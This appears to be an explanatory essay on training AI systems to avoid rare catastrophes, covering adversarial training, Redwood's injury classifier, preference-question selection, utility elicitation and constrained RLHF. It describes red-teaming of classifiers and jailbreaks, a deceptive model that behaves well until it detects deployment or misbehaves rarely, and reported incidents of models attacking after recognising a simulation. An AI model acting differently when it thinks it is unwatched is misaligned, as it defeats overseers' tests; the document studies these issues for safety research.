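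This process provably ends if the agent is good enough at learning from the examples, but no computer could try every environment. Christiano's practical version therefore uses a second AI system as an adversary, which simulates the world and tries to lead the agent into a catastrophe. When it succeeds, the transcript lowers the agent's score and raises the adversary's, and both train on the result. Once the adversary has failed a set number of times, the agent moves on to a real task. The hope is that if the adversary cannot produce a catastrophe, the real world cannot either. Christiano thought the approach had serious problems and would not work on its own.

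The judge should count a transcript as catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision in a situation it could fairly be expected to handle. Otherwise the adversary could win by inventing a world in which everyone dies whatever the agent does. Christiano also expected that people alone would not judge powerful systems well enough, because catastrophic actions might look harmless, so he wanted other AI systems to help them.

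The mathematics of bandit problems gives a rough idea of how much a well-aimed search can save. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among $K$ options and sees how each turns out. Following an idea of Jessica Taylor's, suppose the learner can experiment freely at first, because any catastrophes are simulated or only read by overseers, and must then settle on one option that almost never causes a catastrophe. If it experiments on ordinary situations, the standard method needs a number of trials proportional to

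$$K\left(b+\frac{1}{\tau}\right)^{2}\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^{2}}$$

Here $b$ is the largest ordinary reward, $\tau$ is the risk of catastrophe the designers will tolerate, $\epsilon$ is how far below the best option the final choice may fall, and $\delta$ is the chance that it falls further. The problem is $1/\tau$, which is enormous when the tolerated risk is tiny.

Now suppose the learner also has a guess about which situations lead to catastrophe, and can experiment on those. The guess can be poor, but it has to give each dangerous situation at least $1/a$ of the weight it deserves. The number of trials is then proportional to

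$$K\big(b+a(\epsilon+b)\big)^{2}\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^{2}}$$

and $\tau$ has disappeared. With $b=1$, $\epsilon=0.1$, $a=10$ and a tolerated risk of one in a million, the squared term falls from about a trillion to 144. The comparison flatters the guess, because the first formula is probably too pessimistic. About three million clean trials would be enough to be 95% confident that an option fails less than once in a million, and nobody would need a trillion. But three million is still a lot of trials, and a tolerable guess avoids most of them.

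The guarantee fails if the guess gives no weight at all to some real danger, because then no finite $a$ is large enough. The result also assumes that at least one option never causes a catastrophe. A chatbot usually has such an option because it can refuse to answer, but a car at speed cannot avoid every crash by doing nothing.

A second bandit result drops the separate practice period. An opponent picks the situations, and the learner must decide each round whether to experiment safely or act for real. Over $T$ rounds, both the number of experiments and the total shortfall in reward grow roughly as $T^{5/6}$, only a little slower than $T$, however small the tolerated risk. Ignoring constants, the learner would experiment in about a tenth of its first million rounds, and the share would take a trillion rounds to fall to a hundredth. The learner also needs risk estimates that are never too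 low and not much too high overall.

These results support looking for danger when designers have a fair idea of where it lies. For example, Anthropic or OpenAI can list the main routes to a mass-casualty weapon and write questions about them. Designers can't do this for dangers no one has thought of, and the formulas don't help with those.

### Redwood's injury classifier

Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, tested the adversarial approach on a language model at Christiano's suggestion. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) wanted a system that would continue fan fiction without ever adding a new injury to any character, even one already hurt. They chose injuries as a stand-in for catastrophe because ordinary people can recognise them.

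Their reason for looking beyond ordinary examples applies even if conditions stay the same after training. A developer might be able to pay people to check tens of thousands of outputs during training, and then release a system that produces hundreds of millions. If one output in a million is catastrophic, people who check 50,000 have about a 5% chance of finding one, while 100 million outputs will contain about a hundred. This is probably the best defence of the premise that a system in use may encounter dangers that were missed in training.

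In the experiment, a language model read three sentences of a story and proposed a fourth. A separate classifier estimated the chance that the new sentence introduced an injury, and the system kept asking for new sentences until one passed. The baseline classifier learned from about 166,000 labelled snippets. Ziegler and colleagues then collected examples designed to fool it in three rounds:

- Contractors wrote stories with injuries in them, watched the classifier's score as they edited, and submitted the ones that it scored as safe.
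- GPT-3 paraphrased the successful stories, and people checked whether the new versions still contained an injury.
- Contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

The researchers retrained the classifier after each round, removing enough ordinary snippets to keep the number of training examples the same. After all three rounds, a contractor with the tool needed 26 minutes on average to find a new failure, up from 13 against the baseline. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44, though the 44-minute figure is uncertain (95% confidence interval 31 to 67).

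That is a real improvement, but a small one if the aim is to rule out catastrophe. Someone who searched for an hour could still expect to find a failure. Performance on ordinary stories did not improve measurably. Every version of the classifier, including the baseline, missed two or three of the 2,447 injuries in a test set. The low miss rate came mostly from a very strict threshold, which rejected any sentence that the classifier gave more than about a 0.2% chance of injury. This threw out roughly a quarter of the harmless snippets, yet raters liked the remaining sentences almost as much as unfiltered ones.

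The experiment is weaker evidence about never showing danger than it might appear. About a tenth of the baseline's training snippets contained injuries, so even the baseline had learned from thousands of labelled examples of what it was meant to avoid. Ziegler and colleagues compared common dangers with dangers that people had gone looking for. They did not test a classifier that had never seen an injury, which would be closer to leaving catastrophes out of the questions altogether.

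*Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022) is harsher than Redwood's original paper. In it, Ziegler wrote that the group had fallen well short of its target and that its first announcement had been too positive. After publication, a colleague spent about 40 minutes with the rewriting tool and produced a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of describing an injury, low enough to pass the strict threshold.

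Part of the explanation is that the contractors had mostly supplied borderline cases. They had instructions to push the score as low as possible while keeping some injury in the text, so they hinted at injuries or described them ambiguously. In one typical example, a character suggests that her companion cut someone's throat the day before. Ziegler's retrospective recommends rewarding contractors for the most flagrant failures instead.

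The apparent conflict with the cliff-edge result, where judgments about the approach were enough to keep an agent from falling, comes from a difference between the tasks. An agent has to cross the ground near a cliff before it can fall, so a low score for that ground protects it from the drop. A story can go from a pleasant walk in the garden to exploding eyes in a single sentence, without a mild injury first. Chatbot answers and the porcelain cup are more like the story. For options like these, labels on borderline cases may not cover the worst ones, so the argument for showing people something flagrantly bad is stronger.

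The classifier was also small, with about 300 million parameters, and it failed partly because of poor reading comprehension. It could not even fit the examples from the rewriting tool properly. A current language model would presumably recognise exploding eyes as an injury without special training. Ziegler's retrospective therefore proposes studying catastrophes that require competence, such as breaking into a data centre and feeding its operators false information. A system capable of that should be able to refrain easily if its training gives it the right incentives.

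Another problem is that more capable systems may be able to tell when danger is staged. Ziegler suspected that much of the classifier's apparent improvement came from learning to spot the contractors' style, and that it had become more likely to flag text in that style without becoming safer elsewhere. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, an AXRP podcast episode about the project, he described how a deceptive system could exploit such differences. It could behave well until some obvious change showed that it was no longer in training, or it could misbehave at random, but so rarely that the misbehavior would probably never show up in training.

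When Anthropic replayed one of its 2026 incidents, newer models attacked only after recognising the simulation. They may have attacked because they thought nothing real was at stake, and they were not hiding bad behaviour from a test. But their behaviour depended on whether the danger looked real, so labels on staged attacks may teach a model little about real ones. To address this problem in the classifier, Ziegler proposed retraining it after many small batches of attacks, so that recognisably artificial examples would stop working and contractors would have to write ones that looked like ordinary stories.

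## How much one comparison with a catastrophic option can teach

People can answer only so many questions, so each comparison about a danger leaves less room for others. Whether it is worth asking depends on how designers measure the value of an answer. Many active learning systems use information gain, the expected reduction in the system's uncertainty about the person's preferences. The alternative is value of information, the expected improvement in what the system then does. When one of the options might be catastrophic, these measures can rank two questions in opposite orders.

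### Bits and better decisions

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, write information gain as

$$I(q) = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_{w}\big[H(\text{answer}\mid w)\big]$$

Here $q$ is the question, $w$ is one possible set of preferences, and $\mathbb{E}_w$ averages over all the sets the learner treats as possible. $H$ is entropy, which measures unpredictability in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has 0. The formula takes how unpredictable the answer is to the learner and subtracts how unpredictable it would still be if the learner knew the person's preferences exactly.

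An older rule, volume removal, lacks this subtraction and rates a choice between two identical options as an ideal question. If a robot doesn't know how fast to reach for a plate, volume removal might have it ask someone to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. Hardly anyone could tell these apart, so the answer would be close to a coin toss whatever the person preferred, and would provide almost no information gain.

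Value of information compares the best action after an answer with the best action without one:

$$V(q) = \sum_{y} P(y)\,\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}\big[U(a)\mid y\big] \;-\; \max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}\big[U(a)\big]$$

$U(a)$ is how good action $a$ is for the person, and $y$ runs over the possible answers. A question has value only if at least one answer would change the action. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about blending candy. A change in the price of glucose syrup cuts the best possible profit by $450, from $3,250 to $2,800, but the most profitable recipe stays the same, so asking about the change has no value.

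In *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2019) favour value of information for recommender systems, because often only a small part of what a system could learn affects its recommendation. But calculating it takes a lot of computation, because the program has to find the best action after every possible answer to every possible question, and a catalogue of a million items contains about half a trillion pairs to compare.

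Information gain is often easier to compute, and researchers still use it. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses it to pick comparisons for neural reward models, and *QUIVER* (2026) treats lower uncertainty about preferences as a proxy for better decisions. This shortcut is often reasonable, but it can fail badly when a catastrophe is unlikely.

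### Firm noodles and peanuts

Suppose a kitchen robot is cooking noodles for someone new and can ask them one question. People give the wrong answer 5% of the time because they misread the question or press the wrong button. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The robot could ask whether the person wants the noodles slightly firmer than usual. The usual noodles are worth 0 to the person, and firmer noodles are equally likely to be worth +0.05 or −0.05. Without an answer, both options have an expected value of 0. If the person says "firmer", with a 5% chance that the answer is a slip, the expected gain from firmer noodles is 0.95 × 0.05 − 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.045. That happens half the time, so the question is worth 0.0225. It also yields about 0.71 bits of information, which is the 1 bit of uncertainty about the answer minus the 0.29 bits that come from slips.

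Alternatively, the robot could ask whether the person wants peanuts. Peanuts are worth +1 to nearly everyone, but there is a 0.0005 chance that this person has a severe allergy, in which case they are worth −1,000. Without asking, the robot should add them, since their expected value is 0.9995 − 0.5, or about 0.5. If it asks, it should leave them out whenever the person says "without". This avoids the reaction with probability 0.0005 × 0.95, which raises the expected value by 0.475. It also deprives people of peanuts when they have no allergy and answer wrongly, which lowers the expected value by about 0.05. Asking therefore raises the expected value by about 0.425 overall.

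The comparison with the catastrophic option gives the robot only 0.002 bits of information, because the robot can already predict the answer almost as well as anyone could. Even if nobody had an allergy, 5% of people would say "without" by mistake, and the chance of an allergy raises that to only 5.045%.

The firmness question yields about 370 times as many bits, while the peanut question is worth about 19 times as much. A robot that maximises bits will therefore ask about firmness and add the peanuts. If it asked about peanuts instead and heard "without", its beliefs would hardly change, because the chance of an allergy would still be under 1%, but it should still leave them out of the dinner.

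A stopping rule can make this worse. Bıyık and colleagues let designers subtract a penalty from each question's information gain, and the robot stops asking when no question's gain exceeds its penalty. If the penalty is more than 0.002 bits, the robot will never ask about peanuts.

The severity of the allergy has no effect on the information gain, but it changes the value of the question in a less obvious way:

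| Cost of the reaction | Best action without asking | What one answer can change | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Add peanuts | Nothing | 0 |
| 1,000 | Add peanuts | "Without" keeps them out | 0.425 |
| 10,000 | Leave them out | "With" puts them in | 0.70 |
| 100,000 | Leave them out | Nothing | 0 |

One answer is useful only if the harm from a reaction is between about 105 and 38,000. If the harm is 100, peanuts are still a marginally good bet after the person says "without". If it is 100,000, they are a bad bet even after the person says "with", because that answer could be a slip.

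This gives some support to designers who would keep the very worst options out of comparisons. If an option is bad enough and people's answers are unreliable enough, a single answer should not affect what the system does, but several answers might. If the harm is set at 100,000, two independent answers of "with" would justify adding the peanuts, and asking both questions is worth about 0.78. Vendrov and colleagues use a common type of method that looks only one question ahead. Such a method would give the first question a value of zero and never reach the second. However, the two answers have to be independent, and someone who misread the question once may well misread it again.

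All of this assumes that the robot starts by giving the allergy some chance. If its hypothesis space rules the allergy out, it must treat any answer of "without" as a mistake, so the information gain is exactly zero. The question also has zero value, because the robot adds the peanuts whatever the human answers. If the robot had instead ruled out that peanuts could be harmless, the question would be just as useless, but the robot would leave the peanuts out and nobody would be poisoned.

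### Choosing questions by regret

Regret is how much someone loses when a system acts on the wrong idea of what they want. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, look for the two sets of preferences that would be most costly to confuse, and show the person the best behaviour under each. They measure regret with ratios of costs. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, restate the rule with differences in reward, which makes it easier to apply to the noodles. The learner picks the pair that maximises

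$$P(w^A)\,P(w^B)\,\Big[R_A(\xi^A)-R_A(\xi^B)+R_B(\xi^B)-R_B(\xi^A)\Big]$$

$w^A$ and $w^B$ are the two sets of preferences, $\xi^A$ and $\xi^B$ are the best behaviours under each, and $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the rewards each set assigns.

For firmness, this gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.025. For peanuts, it gives 0.9995 × 0.0005 × 1,001, or about 0.5, so the robot asks about peanuts. If either probability is zero, so is the product, and the robot never asks about a danger it has ruled out, however terrible. The rule also doesn't check whether an answer could change the action, so it leans towards asking about disasters, sometimes without any benefit. With a loss of 100,000, the peanut question scores about 50, although a single answer is worth nothing.

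Wilde and colleagues compared their regret method with information gain on three simulated tasks, running each 200 times with ten questions per run. On a simple driving task, both methods found equally good routes. With more driving features, the regret method came close to the best route in about three quarters of runs by the eighth question, while information gain stopped improving after the sixth. On a task with a mobile robot and 19 weights, nearly all the regret runs had settled on the best route after five questions.

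This is probably because many different weights lead to the same best route, so a learner can waste questions telling them apart. *Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions* (2019), by the same researchers, had already grouped weights by their best route. But the 2020 experiments included no human users and were not about rare catastrophes.

A learner that focuses on behaviour can still neglect rare dangers. Ellis and colleagues criticise information gain for treating every preference as equally important, including those that affect only a few behaviours. Their criticism is fair if the aim is to rank most pairs of behaviours correctly. But a peanut allergy affects only a few dishes, so a learner with that aim might neglect it even more than one that maximises information gain. Ellis and colleagues' method does let designers choose how to measure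 a good match, so designers could give extra weight to rare, severe errors.

Language models are not much better at picking the questions that matter. Tang and colleagues gave four of them 43 planning tasks with missing facts. In one task, a van had to be back by 10:00 instead of 11:40, which changed the best plan, while a similar deadline for a second van did not. The models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that affected the plan and 32% to 41% of similar facts that did not. Tang and colleagues score the loss from a bad plan between 0 and 1 and give every unworkable plan a 1, so their benchmark can't show whether models give extra attention to a catastrophe.

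Calculating the value of a question explicitly seems to help. In *Value of Information* (2026), Dong, Hu and colleagues had language models estimate how much each question would improve the outcome, and ask it only if that outweighed the bother to the user. This matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 settings. However, the alternatives were fixed numbers of questions and confidence thresholds and did not include information gain, and the high-stakes task was worth only ten times as much as the low-stakes one. The method also relies on the model's own probabilities, so a model that rounds one in 2,000 down to zero will not ask about the allergy.

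### A comparison gives an order, not a size

The peanut calculation used a penalty of 1,000, but the robot could not have learned that number from an ordinary comparison. If someone prefers plain noodles to a fatal reaction, the robot learns that the reaction is worse but not how much worse.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, larger gaps between scores produce fewer reversals, so repeating a comparison could in principle reveal the size of the gap. But with a gap of 10, only about one answer in 22,000 would favor the lower-scored option, and with a gap of 1,000 effectively none would. Developers would have to repeat the same question tens of thousands of times to tell these gaps apart, and ordinary mistakes in answering would far outnumber the reversals the model predicts.

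Some methods are designed to ignore the size of the gap between two options. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, direct questions to near-ties because they want the learner to get the order of each pair right. They count a pair as settled once the learner is confident of the order, even if the size of the gap is still very uncertain. That makes sense for two summaries of a news story, but when one option is a catastrophe, the order is usually obvious and designers need to know the size of the gap.

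Health economists find sizes with the standard gamble. A person chooses between a certain outcome and a gamble that leads either to the best outcome or to the worst, usually death. The researcher varies the odds until the person finds the two equally attractive. If the best outcome has probability $p$, then

$$u_{\text{sure}} = p\,u_{\text{best}} + (1-p)\,u_{\text{worst}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad u_{\text{worst}}=\frac{u_{\text{sure}}-p\,u_{\text{best}}}{1-p}$$

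where $u$ is the utility of each outcome. Health economists usually set death at 0 and perfect health at 1, and solve for an illness in between. For a catastrophe, it is more useful to fix two ordinary outcomes and solve for the worst one. Let the best outcome be 1 and the sure outcome 0.99. Someone who is indifferent when the chance of the best outcome is 0.9999 puts the catastrophe at −99. If the indifference point is 0.999, the catastrophe is at −9. A difference of 0.0009 in the answer changes the result elevenfold.

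Designers can still use comparisons to measure how bad a catastrophe is, provided that one of the options is a gamble. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2012) replaces the search for an exact indifference point with yes-or-no questions about gambles, each chosen by its value of information. Someone who refuses the gamble at 0.999 but accepts it at 0.9999 has placed the catastrophe's utility between −9 and −99.

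Another version uses an intermediate outcome to avoid tiny probabilities such as one in 10,000. Robinson, Breckons and colleagues (2025), in *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures*, used this method because weighing a one-day seizure against immediate death is unrealistic and very hard to think about. Suppose someone is indifferent between the sure outcome and a 99% chance of the best outcome with a 1% chance of a broken wrist. That puts the broken wrist at 0. If the same person is indifferent between the broken wrist and a 99% chance of the best outcome with a 1% chance of catastrophe, the catastrophe is again at −99. If the second answer had been 98%, the catastrophe would have been at −49, which is a large error but much smaller than an elevenfold one.

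### How stable the answers are

Surveys that use the standard gamble tend to agree more closely on average preferences than on individual ones. In *Feasibility of assessing utilities with a single-item standard gamble questionnaire*, Blome, Kähler and colleagues (2021) asked 150 German melanoma patients what risk of death they would accept to avoid different side effects and outcomes. The mean utilities were within 0.02 of those in an earlier American study that used interviews, but the medians differed by up to 0.21. For mild-to-moderate side effects with abnormal blood tests, the medians were 0.99 and 0.94. The first implies that death is 100 times as bad as those side effects, and the second implies that it is about 17 times as bad.

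About 11% of the patients in each study put the scenarios in an impossible order, for example by rating blindness in both eyes as better than blindness in one. In the German study, 22% of patients said the questions upset them.

Repeat tests show moderate stability at best:

- *Examining the Feasibility and Acceptability of Valuing the Arabic Version of SF-6D* reports a second interview with 21 people after three to four weeks. The reliability coefficient was 0.67, where 1 means perfect agreement. Six of the 21 reversed the order of the two worst health states.
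- In *Impact of Diabetic Retinopathy on Health-related Quality of Life in Iranian Diabetics*, reliability ranged from 0.58 to 0.77.
- Adolescents were less consistent. In *Testing the feasibility of eliciting preferences for health states from adolescents*, the rank correlation between first and second answers was only 0.25 to 0.37.

These surveys also measured risk much more coarsely than a catastrophe would require. Robinson and colleagues varied the chance of death in steps of ten percentage points, so the smallest risk they offered was 10%. Blome and colleagues asked for a number of patients out of 100. Neither design could distinguish a risk of one in 1,000 from one in 10,000.

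The standard gamble can also give biased answers. It tends to produce different values from the time trade-off, which asks how many years of life a person would give up for better health. In *QALYs without bias?*, Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019) found that the differences disappeared once they corrected for several influences, including loss aversion and people's tendency to misjudge probabilities. If someone gives too much weight to a one-in-10,000 risk of catastrophe, the standard gamble will overstate how bad they consider the catastrophe.

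It is not obvious that designers should make such corrections. Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2026) note in *Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment* that researchers still disagree about whether loss aversion is a mistake, and that replacing people's stated choices with a statistician's corrected version raises doubts about democratic legitimacy.

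A single person's answer is therefore unlikely to measure the size of a catastrophe more precisely than to within a factor of several, but that may be good enough. In the kitchen example, one answer is useful for sizes from about 105 to 38,000, so a designer could still use a rough estimate to decide whether to ask.

### When no odds are good enough

Some people may reject the gamble for every value of $p$ below 1. Philosophers and economists call such a preference lexical, because it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same. Someone with a lexical preference against catastrophe always takes the option with the lower risk of it, and considers everything else only to break ties. No finite number can describe how bad that person considers the catastrophe.

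This is hard to detect with surveys. *Impact of caregiver and parenting status on time trade-off and standard gamble* assigned a utility of 0.95, the top of the scale, to anyone unwilling to gamble at all. People who would accept a one-in-a-million risk therefore get the same score as people who would accept none. Some may also refuse because they find it offensive to put a value on a life.

The standard reply appeals to the continuity axiom, an assumption of expected utility theory. Under this axiom, if a person prefers A to B and B to C, there is some probability strictly between 0 and 1 at which they are indifferent between B for certain and a gamble on A and C. Defenders of the axiom point out that someone may insist no meal is worth any risk of death, then drive across town to a better restaurant. Almost any two options differ slightly in their risk of death, so a person with a truly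 lexical preference for avoiding death would almost never choose on the basis of taste, money or convenience.

The driver may never have thought about the risk, though, and ignoring a risk is different from accepting it. Theorists can also drop the continuity assumption and describe preferences with an ordered list of utilities instead of a single number. A less extreme view is that people refuse catastrophic risks above some threshold and ignore those below it. But small risks add up, and a one-in-a-million risk per journey becomes a total risk of about 1% over 10,000 journeys.

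The reply seems convincing against lexical preferences taken literally, but weaker against someone who would refuse every gamble that a survey could realistically offer. For the kitchen robot, both kinds of preference may lead to the same choice at first. If the allergic reaction has a disutility of 100,000, or if avoiding it has lexical priority, the robot should omit the peanuts after one answer of "with". After two independent answers of "with", a disutility of 100,000 would allow the peanuts, but a lexical preference would still forbid them because a tiny chance of an allergy remains.

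## Forbidding catastrophe in advance and learning to avoid it

Asking an exoskeleton's wearer whether it may make them fall down the stairs has no value, because no sensible designer would allow that even if the wearer said yes. The designer can forbid such falls in advance and ask only about preferences such as step length and pelvis tilt.

This is the case for a hard constraint, a prohibition that designers fix in advance and that no amount of reward or evidence can outweigh. The alternative is learned avoidance, in which the system picks up a tendency to stay away from danger from labelled examples. In practice, people use the word "constraint" for at least four different things:

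- giving zero probability to any preference that favours catastrophe
- attaching a fixed penalty to whatever the learner classes as unsafe
- limiting the average harm of what the system does
- writing down what the system must never do

A fixed penalty and a limit on average harm only make catastrophe expensive, so neither is a hard constraint in the strict sense.

### Zero and a very large number

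Suppose a learner starts with a one-in-a-million chance that people like a car to leave the road. People who liked it would pick a clip of it 95% of the time, and everyone else would pick it by mistake 5% of the time. Each such pick multiplies the odds by 19, so five in a row, even from pranksters, raise the chance to 71%. If the learner starts with a chance of zero, no number of picks can raise it.

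ReQueST, the method that asks people about made-up behaviour before an agent acts, uses a fixed penalty. In its navigation task, a good state was worth +1 and an unsafe one −10. The agent could walk around the trap, and it did. But with those rewards, eleven steps in the goal outweigh one step in the trap, so an agent that planned far enough ahead would have gone through the trap if that had been the only path to the goal. A larger penalty makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because an agent that stands to gain 1 will still accept a one-in-two-million chance of losing a million.

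Designers may want the penalty for catastrophe to be finite. Every car journey carries some risk of a fatal crash, so a car that refused all such risk would never drive. A finite penalty lets the car drive while avoiding needless danger. The hard part is choosing its size, since people's answers probably leave it uncertain by a factor of several.

### What a limit on average cost allows

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Safe RLHF*, used a separate model of harm to train chatbots. They worried that raters giving one overall verdict on two answers would have to weigh helpfulness against harm. For example, when asked how to become a serial killer, one model refuses and another starts to give advice about careful planning. The second answer is more helpful to the person asking, but much more harmful. The researchers therefore asked raters which answer was more helpful and, separately, which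 was more harmful. Raters also labelled each answer safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories.

The helpfulness judgments train an ordinary reward model. The harm judgments train a cost model, $C$, by making this quantity small, averaged over all the pairs:

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_w)-C(y_l)\big)\;-\;\log\sigma\big(s_w\,C(y_w)\big)\;-\;\log\sigma\big(s_l\,C(y_l)\big)$$

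Here $y_w$ is the more harmful answer and $y_l$ the less harmful one. The labels $s_w$ and $s_l$ are +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the Bradley–Terry model again. The other two push the costs of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it, as if raters had also compared each answer with an imaginary one on the border between safe and unsafe. These two terms set the cost model's zero point, which comparisons alone can't do.

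Dai and colleagues first wrote down the rule one would want, that every answer to every prompt must have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee that for all possible answers, so they replaced it with a limit on the average:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big]+d\le 0$$

$R$ is the helpfulness score, and a higher $d$ makes the limit stricter. Training enforces the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, $\lambda$, which sets how heavily harm is penalized. The reward for each answer is $R-\lambda C$, and $\lambda$ rises while the average cost is over the limit and falls while it is under.

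Changing the limit from "every answer" to "on average" can allow catastrophic answers. Suppose a model's harmless answers each have a cost of −5 and a recipe for a nerve agent has a cost of +20. (These numbers are invented, but costs in Dai and colleagues' test data covered about this range.) If the limit on the average is zero, one answer in five could be the recipe, because four harmless answers cancel it out. Tightening the limit to −4 reduces that share to one in 25. But if the harmless answers then become more harmless, with a cost of −12 each, the permitted share rises to one in four.

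*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this "safety compensation" and gives evidence that it happens. Models that already met the average limit still produced many unsafe answers, and more training against the average didn't help. Training that stopped safe answers from offsetting unsafe ones reduced the number of unsafe answers.

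A model need not use up its allowance, but the reward model pushes it to, because raters who judge only helpfulness will tend to prefer a working recipe to a refusal when someone asks for one. Giving the recipe a cost of 5 million would cut the permitted share to about one in a million. But the cost model can't learn such a number, because neither a comparison nor a safe-or-unsafe label records how much worse one answer is than another.

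*Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) recommends constrained training for language models because even infrequent dangerous outputs are unacceptable. That is a good reason to use a constraint, but a limit on average cost is the wrong kind because it can still allow infrequent dangerous outputs.

### Three attempts to tighten the limit

A model can also meet an average limit on its training sample by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with a method they call HC-RLHF. During training, the average cost plus a margin for sampling error has to stay below the limit. Afterwards, the finished model answers prompts that the researchers had held back, and a program calculates

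$$\bar C+\frac{s}{\sqrt m}\,t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}$$

where $\bar C$ is the average cost of the $m$ test answers and $s$ is their standard deviation. The factor $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution and grows as $\delta$, the tolerated chance of a wrong verdict, gets smaller. If the result is over the limit, the program returns "No Solution Found" and no model.

In 30 trials with a small model and $\delta$ at 10%, HC-RLHF never returned a model that broke the limit. Thirty trials without a failure are just enough to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 10%. The researchers also tightened the limit in steps from 0 to −12, in a test they ran only once. HC-RLHF met the limit at every step, while ordinary Safe RLHF missed it at −9 and −12. GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's answers more harmless than Safe RLHF's on 46 of 100 prompts, and less harmless on 29.

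Being able to return no model is an advance, because most training methods always return one. But the guarantee covers only the average. A test on 4,000 prompts, the number held back in the second experiment, has a 99.6% chance of containing no example of a one-in-a-million catastrophe, in which case neither the average nor the standard deviation will reflect it. The guarantee also assumes that people send the same kinds of prompts after release as before, but anyone trying to misuse the model has good reason to send different ones.

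The scale has a more basic problem. HC-RLHF drops the safe-or-unsafe labels and trains its cost model on comparisons alone, so nothing ties a cost of zero to the border between harmless and harmful answers. It's therefore unclear what a model that passes the test has been shown to avoid.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) addresses rare catastrophes. It requires the trained model to be no more likely than a reference model to exceed any given level of harm, rather than limiting only the average. Under that condition, many harmless answers can't make up for a catastrophic one. But if the reference model gives a catastrophic answer once in a million tries, the condition allows the trained model to do so just as often.

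Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, keep the average and change the price. Their system maximises

$$J_R-\lambda\,\max(J_C,\,0)$$

where $J_R$ is the average reward, $J_C$ is the amount by which average cost exceeds the limit, and $\lambda$ no longer moves. A large enough $\lambda$ provably keeps any overshoot small. If rewards lie between 0 and 10, a weight of 100 holds it to 0.1. In their experiments, however, the researchers used a moderate weight that they had picked by trial, so the certificate may not cover the models they trained. They also acknowledge that the method enforces safety on average and not answer by answer, which they think would make training brittle.

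They tested 120 unseen jailbreaks, prompts that people write to get round a model's safety training. Their model gave 14 unsafe answers and Safe RLHF's gave 98. That's a big improvement, but they scored the answers with their own cost model, which had also supplied the safety signal in training. People who compared the two models on a mixed set of 1,172 prompts found the new model less harmful on 677 and more harmful on 455. Even by the cost model's more favorable count, more than a tenth of the jailbreaks worked, so the training did not amount to a prohibition.

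### Prohibitions in writing

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish long documents on how their models should behave, and both documents include a few things the models must never do. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* consists mostly of considerations for the model to weigh, because the company wants Claude to cope with situations that no rule covers. Its only rigid rules are what it calls hard constraints, and it explains the reasons for them in the hope that the model will agree. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes this approach as a departure from the earlier constitution, which was basically a list of principles.

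One of the "red-line principles" in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is that the company's models should "never be used to facilitate critical and high severity harms", such as crimes against humanity. Some of the red lines bind the company rather than the model. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* mentions a promise never to use hidden instructions in the company's own products, such as ChatGPT, to make the model deliberately less objective. OpenAI rewrote much of the *Model Spec* in October 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found the red lines unchanged.

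Of the four kinds, only these constraints match what most people imagine a constraint to be, because they rule out acts such as war crimes without weighing them against helpfulness. But the model has to learn them through training. According to The Decoder, Anthropic uses the constitution to generate synthetic training data. A rule that is absolute on paper therefore becomes learned avoidance, in which the word "never" has no special force and the model still assigns some probability to every sentence it could write. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution.

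Developers can back up the text with a separate filter that blocks whatever it detects without exception, but it only protects against what it can detect.

### Recognising what the rule forbids

A system that is forbidden to cause catastrophes still has to recognize them. Redwood Research decided in advance to forbid new injuries, without asking raters whether injuries were acceptable, but its classifier still let through a sentence about exploding eyes.

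The same thing can happen with a far more capable system. In the cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, a rule against breaking into real companies would have helped only if the models had recognised that the companies were real. OpenAI's revised Spec tries to settle this kind of doubt in advance by requiring models to treat the side effects of their actions as real unless someone explicitly tells them otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or an evaluation. Mowshowitz wonders why the rule covers only side effects, but the exception for being told otherwise may be the bigger weakness. The prompts in Anthropic's exercises stated that the models had no internet access, and a model could easily have taken that as permission to treat side effects as not real.

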